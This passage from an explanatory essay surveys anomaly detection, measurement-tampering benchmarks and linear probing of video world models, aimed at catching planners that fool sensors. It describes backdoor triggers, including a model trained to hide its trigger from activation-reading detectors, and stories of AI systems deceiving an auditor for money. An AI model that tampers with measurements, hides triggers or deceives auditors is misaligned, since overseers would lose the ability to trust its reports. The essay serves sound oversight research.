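Even an imperfect detector would help in the earlier example. If it flagged 95 percent of the tampering plans and 10 percent of the honest ones, about 7 tampering plans and 45 honest ones would remain among the top scorers, and the chance of choosing a tampering plan would fall from 75 to 14 percent. A larger search could raise that chance again, because the planner would find more of the tampering plans the detector misses.

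In 2022, the Alignment Research Center had no satisfactory definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. Its later *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a deeper difficulty. A predictor might forecast the footage correctly without containing any usable information about whether the sensors work, so it would have no basis for an honest answer about whether they do.

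Video world models could easily end up in this position. A model may have learned only that a picture of a still pedestal tends to stay the same, whatever happens out of view. Or it may have lost information it once had, like the generator whose history no longer included the lit stove. If the arm covers the puddle for long enough, the model will still correctly predict the clean-looking tray, but it may no longer contain any information about the puddle to elicit.

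### Tests on planted behaviour

Researchers have tested anomaly detectors mostly on behaviour they planted themselves, because they can then check every result. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to flag answers that followed the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

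They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. No detector worked on every model and task. One method averaged 0.94 on the model Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It had also analysed the test questions as a group, without their labels, but the owner of a vault needs to catch the first theft and can't wait for several.

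*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a method that doesn't read the model's activations. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the network and measures each copy's loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The anomaly score is high when the new input's losses don't follow those of the trusted inputs.

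They tested it on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a network give the answer an attacker chose. An image classifier with a backdoor might label any picture containing a certain checkerboard pattern as an aeroplane. Defences were scored by AUROC, on which a useless defence gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On small image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only one training image in 1,000 carried the trigger, the method's score fell to 0.63 and the best earlier defence's to 0.59. The method scored at least 0.98 on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, including one trained to hide its trigger from detectors that read activations, on which the best competing method scored 0.91.

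A backdoor is probably easier to detect than a fake diamond. Its trigger works through a separate mechanism that the attacker added to the network, whereas a video model might use nearly the same computations about light and surfaces to predict images of real and fake diamonds. The method also needs examples in which both the internal computation and the result are known to be normal. It runs the network many times for each input, which would take a lot of compute for a large video generator.

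### Measurement tampering in code and stories

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmarks for tampering itself, four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. One dataset recreates the vault in code. A Python list contains a diamond, and short pieces of code written for a robber and a protector change the list. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printout of its contents.

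In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has already rewritten the code for the other two measurements so that they always come out positive. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a *fake positive*. The task is to tell fake positives from real ones, using true labels only for simple examples in which nobody could have tampered successfully.

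One of the researchers' more successful techniques uses failed tampering attempts. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple model that takes another model's internal activations as input, to recognize these inconsistent cases, then used it to check for tampering in cases where all the measurements agreed. A robot laboratory could try the same technique with several cameras, as long as some tampering attempts affect only some of the cameras.

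On the vault examples, four techniques did better than simple baselines, though none matched a probe trained on the true labels. On stories about AI systems that must earn money and may deceive an auditor, the best technique was useful but far from perfect. On the set closest to everyday programming, where wrong functions can pass all their tests, no technique came close to the performance possible with the true labels. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples or had a language model write it, and no system had discovered it while searching for a better score.

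### What a test on a video model would need

All of these experiments used text, code or small image classifiers. There appears to be no published test of tampering detection on a large video world model, so we don't know how well the methods would work on one.

The Alignment Research Center has suggested a toy version close to this. A robot moves around a grid with pushable rocks and a diamond, which sits on a plate that measures weight. Two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the robot's actions, and researchers must then distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that put diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. The organization expects a reporter trained in the ordinary way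 to succeed, because in such a simple world simulating a human viewer is no easier than reporting the truth. It expects the task to be harder to solve by anomaly detection.

A larger version could use a physics simulator with a robot arm, a cup, and a few boards and photographs that the arm can move in front of the camera. The simulator would record where the cup really is. Researchers would train a video model on footage of all kinds, including tampering, then train a reporter only on scenes that people can judge correctly. They would test the reporter on scenes where a photograph hides a spill.

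Researchers would have to rule out two other explanations before attributing a wrong answer to the reporter. The video model might predict the tampered footage badly, for example by letting the spill show through the photograph, and the test would then be about false physics. Or the model might predict the footage well without representing the spill at all. Researchers could check for this second problem by training a probe on the simulator's true labels, as Roger and colleagues did for the vault in code. If even that probe couldn't find the spill, the reporter probably had no information about it to report.

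## Reading physical state from inside a video model

A researcher can check whether probes recover simpler facts from a video model, such as how fast a ball is rolling, before looking for a spill behind a photograph. Several groups tried this in 2026, on models that generate video and on models that only analyse it. Their probes recovered a good deal of physics in simple scenes, but the results for objects that the camera can't see are much weaker.

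### How a linear probe works

While a video model processes a clip, each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. The researcher averages these vectors over some or all of the tokens, which leaves one vector h of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w · h + b.

If the question is how fast a ball is moving, ŷ is the estimated speed. For a yes-or-no question, a further function squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The video model itself stays frozen. The researcher fits only w and b, on clips for which she knows the answer y, often by minimizing

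Σ_i (y_i − w · h_i − b)² + λ ‖w‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights small. This method is ridge regression. The usual score for a probe that estimates a quantity is

R² = 1 − Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average answer. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. A probe can also score below 0 if its estimates are worse than the average.

A good score on the clips used to fit a probe is weak evidence that it can read speed from the activations. With 160 clips and 5,120 activations, the probe has enough weights to reproduce any list of 160 speeds, including a random one. Researchers therefore score it on held-out clips. They also have to keep all the frames of a clip in the same set, either fitting or held-out, because a probe fitted on frame 10 could otherwise match frame 11 to the same clip and output that clip's speed.

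A good held-out score can have several explanations, and controls can distinguish them. One control fits the same kind of probe to the model's input. If the speed is just as easy to read there, the model's processing did not make it easier to extract. A second control gives each clip the answer from a different clip and refits the probe. The score should drop sharply, and if it doesn't, information is leaking between the fitting clips and the test clips. A third moves the probe to tokens away from the ball. If the speed is equally readable there, the probe may depend on a property of the whole scene.

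If a probe passes all these checks, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

### Running a generator backwards

A video generator normally works on its own clips, so it has no internal states that belong to a clip from somewhere else. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, obtained such states by running the sampler in reverse. Generation moves from noise at k = 0 to a clean latent at k = 1 by adding small multiples of the predicted velocity. They started from the latent of an existing clip and subtracted them:

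z_k = z_{k+Δ} − Δ · v_θ(z_{k+Δ}, k + Δ, c).

An exact reversal would need the velocity at z_k, which the program hasn't computed yet, so it uses the velocity at the point it has already reached. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to the step size. The program took 100 steps back to noise and saved the activations of every layer on the way.

The clips came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. Linear probes classified each clip by itself. Halfway along the path, their accuracy averaged over all layers was 81.27 percent for the smallest version of Wan, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The figure was 71.36 percent for V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict features of hidden parts of a video instead of pixels. Probes on the compressed latents that Wan receives were right half the time, which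 is chance. So the information becomes readable inside the transformer, although the model was trained only to remove noise.

An accuracy of 81 percent is impressive for a model that nobody trained to judge physics, but it is too low for detecting impossible clips when they are rare. If 100 of 10,000 clips were impossible and the probe classified 81 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 81 impossible clips and 1,881 possible ones, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. On IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, accuracy fell to between 55 and 68 percent for every model in the study.

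The accuracy of the readings also depended on using small steps. When Esmati and colleagues ran Wan backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, even though the recovered noise still regenerated the clip with only mild loss of quality. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video, and that a coarse reversal strays from this path. Such a probe might therefore fail on a real-time generator that takes only a few steps, unless the extra training that lets the generator use fewer steps also compensates for this problem.

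### Speed, momentum and gravity

Simpler quantities don't seem to require following the exact path. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) added fresh noise to finished clips and passed each one through the model once. They used larger generators than the first study and took the true value of every quantity from a physics simulator. They used 200 clips for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air. Gravity varied from clip to clip, so a model couldn't rely on the usual value.

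The table gives the average R² on held-out clips when signal and noise were equally strong. The scores in brackets are for the same kind of probe on the model's input, which consists of the noisy latents and the clean first frame.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of the colliding balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
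| Gravity acting on the flying ball | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

Speed is easy to read from the input because the autoencoder packs several frames into each latent. Gravity is a better test because it appears only in how the speed changes. The model can't create information about gravity that its input lacks, but it evidently combines frames so that gravity is much easier to extract. With shuffled labels, the probes scored −0.056 on average, so the scores in the table don't come from a leak.

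The information is mostly in the tokens around the object. The probes in the table used only the tokens in a small disk around each ball, about 1 to 2 percent of the total in the single-ball scenes. When Kneifl and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the R² for gravity dropped to between 0.13 and 0.23. Total momentum, which depends on both balls, was easier to read from all the tokens. They also tested disks of the same size placed away from the ball. A disk that moved as the ball's mirror image still gave some information about direction, but one that stayed still gave far less.

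This is convenient for an overseer who knows where the cup is. The simulator supplied the object's position in the experiment, but in a real video she would need a program to track it. If the cup is behind the robot's forearm, it isn't obvious which tokens she should read.

To test whether the probes had learned about motion or only about these particular scenes, the researchers replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, the overhead camera with a side view, or two balls with five. Without adjustment, the probes had a median R² of only 0.16, but their estimates still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.896. The scale and zero point of the estimates had shifted. After the researchers corrected these two numbers using ten labelled clips from each new scene, the median R² was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, but only 0.295 for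 Open-Sora. Open-Sora had scored nearly as well as the others on rolling speed in the original scene, so a developer can't use a probe's score in one scene to judge how well it will transfer to others.

### Which models are easiest to read

Researchers found physical information in video encoders before they looked for it in generators. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, trained on ordinary footage, could tell possible events from impossible ones, and that even a model with 115 million parameters was more than 85 percent accurate. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues looked for where this ability arises in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, an encoder trained to fill in missing pixels. The accuracy of their probes jumped from near chance to between 85 and 95 percent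 about a third of the way through the layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Speed was readable from the first layers, but the direction of motion became readable only at the jump.

The geometry of the encoder's representations suggests that it does not use the direction of motion to decide whether an event is possible. Only 7 to 13 percent of the space that encodes plausibility overlaps with the space that encodes direction. Joseph and colleagues argue that, unlike a physics engine, these models have no compact set of physical variables that they reuse for every task. A probe that reads motion correctly therefore provides little evidence about whether other computations in the model use that motion.

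The ranking of generators above encoders is less settled than the 81 and 71 percent suggest. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with LTX-Video, a diffusion generator. Besides linear probes, it used *attentive* probes, small networks that process all the tokens and can combine them across time. The table shows each family's best result, in percent.

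| Benchmark and probe | V-JEPA | VideoMAE | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, linear | 48.4 | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| IntPhys 2, attentive | 66.0 | 73.9 | 48.4 |
| Minimal Video Pairs, linear | 47.9 | 36.0 | 50.2 |
| Minimal Video Pairs, attentive | 95.0 | 91.9 | 83.0 |

These scores look low because the scoring is strict. In IntPhys 2, a probe has to rank both possible clips of a scene above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. In Minimal Video Pairs, it has to get both clips of a pair right.

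The generator does as well as the encoders or slightly better with linear probes, which roughly fits what Esmati and colleagues found, but it comes last on both benchmarks with attentive probes. The disagreement between the two studies is therefore mainly about which probe to trust. A linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form, while an attentive probe may compute part of the answer itself, in which case its score reflects the probe as well as the model. The IntPhys 2 results come from only 51 test scenes, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

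A further control casts doubt on what some of these probes measure. Shuffling the frames of each clip, which destroys the order of events, did not change the score of the attentive probe for V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys 2 at all. Repeating a single frame lowered the score sharply, so the probe did need several frames, but apparently not in the right order. An overseer who wants to know whether a cup fell before or after the gripper opened would need a probe whose score drops when the frames are shuffled.

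### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change the activations. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer's output at a time while a model generated a clip, ran the finished clip backwards, and used their probes to measure how much less plausible it had become. In Wan, noise did the most harm in layers 3 to 5 of 30, but the probes read plausibility best around layer 22. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first layers, and LTX in its early and late ones. The most readable layers are therefore not the ones that most influence the result. The test is crude, though, because noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can spoil the whole picture, which may then look implausible to a probe for reasons unrelated to physics.

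*Activation steering* is more precise. Instead of noise, the researcher adds a chosen direction, usually the probe's own weights:

h′ = h + α w / ‖w‖,

where α sets the strength. If w stands for "rolling right" and the model uses that information, the ball should roll right. Kneifl and colleagues used a close variant that turns each token's activations about a quarter of the way towards the direction. They applied it at one layer, during the first quarter of the denoising steps. They began with 52 noise draws from which each model, left alone, generated a ball rolling left.

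| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Text prompt asks for right: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Steered left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steered left: ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

This is good evidence that the direction the probe reads affects the video, since steering worked better than asking in words, and steering the other way never sent the ball right. But the last row shows a side effect in Open-Sora. Steering left should have changed nothing, yet two thirds of the balls no longer moved clearly left. Steering had no comparable success with quantities other than direction, so for gravity and momentum there is evidence that the information is readable but not that these models use it to draw the frames.

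Some steering results are weaker than they look. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) fitted a probe for impossible events to layer 5 of VideoMAE and added the probe's direction to the activations. The probe's probability of "impossible" went to 1, or to 0 when he subtracted the direction. But adding α w / ‖w‖ to the activations h, where w is the probe's weight vector, always raises the probe's logit by α ‖w‖, whatever the clip shows. Alam also found that steering at layers 6 to 11 didn't change the reading at layer 5, and took this as a sign that the physics is localized. Later layers can't affect earlier ones, so any direction would have given the same result. VideoMAE generated no video in the experiment, so there was no independent evidence that its expectations had changed.

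Joseph and colleagues tried a different intervention on V-JEPA 2. Around the layers where plausibility becomes readable, some attention heads mostly combine tokens that are close together in space and time. Suppressing this local processing reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and plausibility accuracy from 78.3 to 61.7 percent, but hardly affected object recognition in still images. The model therefore needs this processing to produce the physical information, though the experiment doesn't show whether or how it later uses that information.

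### Existing clips and the model's own mistakes

The subtitle of *The Invisible Hand of Physics* states that video diffusion models "know more than they show". That study and Kneifl and colleagues' probing experiments both fed existing videos into a model and read its activations, so neither establishes that a model's activations encoded the correct physics while it was generating a particular false clip. A model's activations may indicate that a ball has vanished in an existing video, yet show no sign of a problem when the model generates a video in which a ball vanishes.

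The closest evidence comes from *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026), which trained small networks on activations from generated clips that people had rated for physical common sense, then used them to score unfinished videos. The model started four videos from different noise, and the program dropped the two with the worst scores partway through and one more later. On CogVideoX-2B, the remaining video did as well on a physics benchmark as the best of four finished videos, and the process took 37 percent less time. Dropping videos at random gave 0.490 on the benchmark, compared with 0.515 when using the networks' scores, so most of the quality didn't depend on reading the activations.

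The signal was modest. On new clips the networks reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe trained on one generator's clips and tested on another's averaged 0.538, barely better than chance. The labels came from people who watched the finished videos, so the network learned to predict what viewers object to. Those labels don't mark errors that viewers miss, such as a cup that is slightly too heavy.

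A direct test would use the false successes described earlier. A researcher could give a robot world model commands that would make the gripper miss a cup, then have it generate the video. When the video shows a successful lift anyway, she would check whether a probe for contact, read during generation, had indicated a miss. If it often had, the model would have contained the information that the gripper missed even though its video showed a lift. An overseer could then treat disagreement between the probe and the video as a warning that the video may be wrong.

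### What the camera doesn't show

How much a probe can recover depends on why the fact is invisible. Speed and gravity don't appear in any single frame, but several frames together determine them. There is good evidence that probes can recover such quantities, at least for a few rigid objects in uncluttered scenes. Probes can't recover quantities that the video doesn't determine. Kneifl and colleagues gave all their balls the same density, so that a ball's size revealed its mass. Otherwise, they note, no probe could recover the momentum, because a light and a heavy ball would look the same. Similarly, a probe can't tell whether the opaque cup is full or empty unless something in the footage, such as the way the arm moves, reveals the weight.

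An object that has disappeared from view is harder, because the model has to retain information about it. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball and carries it along. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns the visible parts of a video into features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of the missing parts. For the whole 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a linear probe on the encoder's activations for the box could tell whether there was a ball inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. But when the predictor had to fill in the features for the scene after the box opened, the encoder's probe found a ball in only 2 percent of scenes after a half-second delay, and in none after longer delays.

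Here the model contains a fact that its prediction leaves out, although V-JEPA 2 predicts features rather than watchable frames. The encoder didn't need memory to succeed, because it processes all 32 frames together and can use those from before the box closed. A generator that has dropped its early frames couldn't do that. When the researchers inserted a coin into footage of a real hand, the encoder itself lost track of the coin once the hand closed over it. The probe's accuracy was 0.75 to 0.89 while the palm was open and 0.56 to 0.59 once it had closed.

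Training can add the missing expectation. After 3,000 further steps on scenes with containers, the predictor's predictions included the ball in every test scene, while the results for two controls, an empty box and a ball that had left the picture, stayed near zero. In a related test, however, the retrained predictor kept predicting a hidden ball for more than a second even when later frames showed there was none. Xie and Alanwar call what it had learned a prior, or default assumption. The training also raised the score on a standard physics benchmark from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. Training on scenes without containers raised it too, so the score doesn't show whether a model tracks hidden objects.

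Tests of finished videos fit this picture. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested generators on processes that continue while hidden from view, such as an air mattress that deflates with the lights off. In videos from Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process moved forward 84.6 percent of the time when it stayed in view and 17.4 percent of the time when it didn't. For Genie 3, which had to turn its camera away and back, the figure was 2.9 percent. These tests don't show whether the models lost the information or had it and failed to draw it. A probe would help, but to train one, a researcher needs to know what really happened out of view. A simulator can supply this. A vision-language judge can't, as *World Observer* (2026) points out, because it can only assess whether an object's reappearance looks natural. Some developers avoid the problem by storing the positions of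 off-screen objects outside the network, where an overseer can look them up. *WorldCraft* (2026) does this for objects that a user moves.

Tampering is a different kind of fact because it concerns how the picture relates to the world. None of these studies tests for it, and their successes give limited reason to think it can be read from inside a model. Predicting a ball's path requires something like its speed, so training rewards a model for working the speed out. As with the puddle under the arm, training does not reward the model for tracking a table hidden by a photograph unless the photograph might come down again. The closest evidence is the probe trained on true labels for the vault in code, but it was used on a language model, and the tampering was written out in the text.

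### Before an overseer could rely on a probe

A probe for the puddle under the robot's arm would need training labels from clips where what is visible differs from what is there. Suppose that in ordinary clips, ten activations all equal 1 when there is a cup on the table and 0 when there isn't. Nine of them respond to a cup being visible, and one responds to a cup being there. Ridge regression gives identical activations equal weight, so each gets a tenth. If a photograph of a cup then hides an empty table, the nine activations stay at 1, the tenth drops to 0, and the probe outputs 0.9. The probe is mostly a human simulator, in the sense of the previous section, although every training label was correct. A few hundred more ordinary clips wouldn't change this, but labelled clips with photographs would, because only the tenth activation matches the labels in those clips.

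Such labels are easy to get in a simulator, but a probe trained there has to transfer to real cameras. Suppose it outputs 0 for an empty table and 1 for a cup in the simulator, but 0.6 and 0.9 in the laboratory. It still ranks the clips correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would report a cup every time. Ten ordinary clips from the laboratory might be enough to correct the scale, as they were for rolling balls. They wouldn't show whether the probe still works when someone tampers. To test that, the laboratory would have to stage tampering with real props, such as a photograph in front of a lens, and it could only stage the kinds it had thought of.

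The researcher would also want evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. Information that helps to predict later frames has to stay roughly accurate, because errors in it make the predictions worse and training corrects them. Training doesn't correct information that is only a by-product in this way, so it may be correct in every test and still drift after the next round of training. She could check by steering the model, much like altering the forecasts inside robot policies. She would push the activations towards "spill" while the arm covers the tray, then let the generator continue until the arm lifts. If coffee appears on the tray, and an equally strong push in an unrelated direction doesn't produce any, the model was using that information to generate what lay under the arm.
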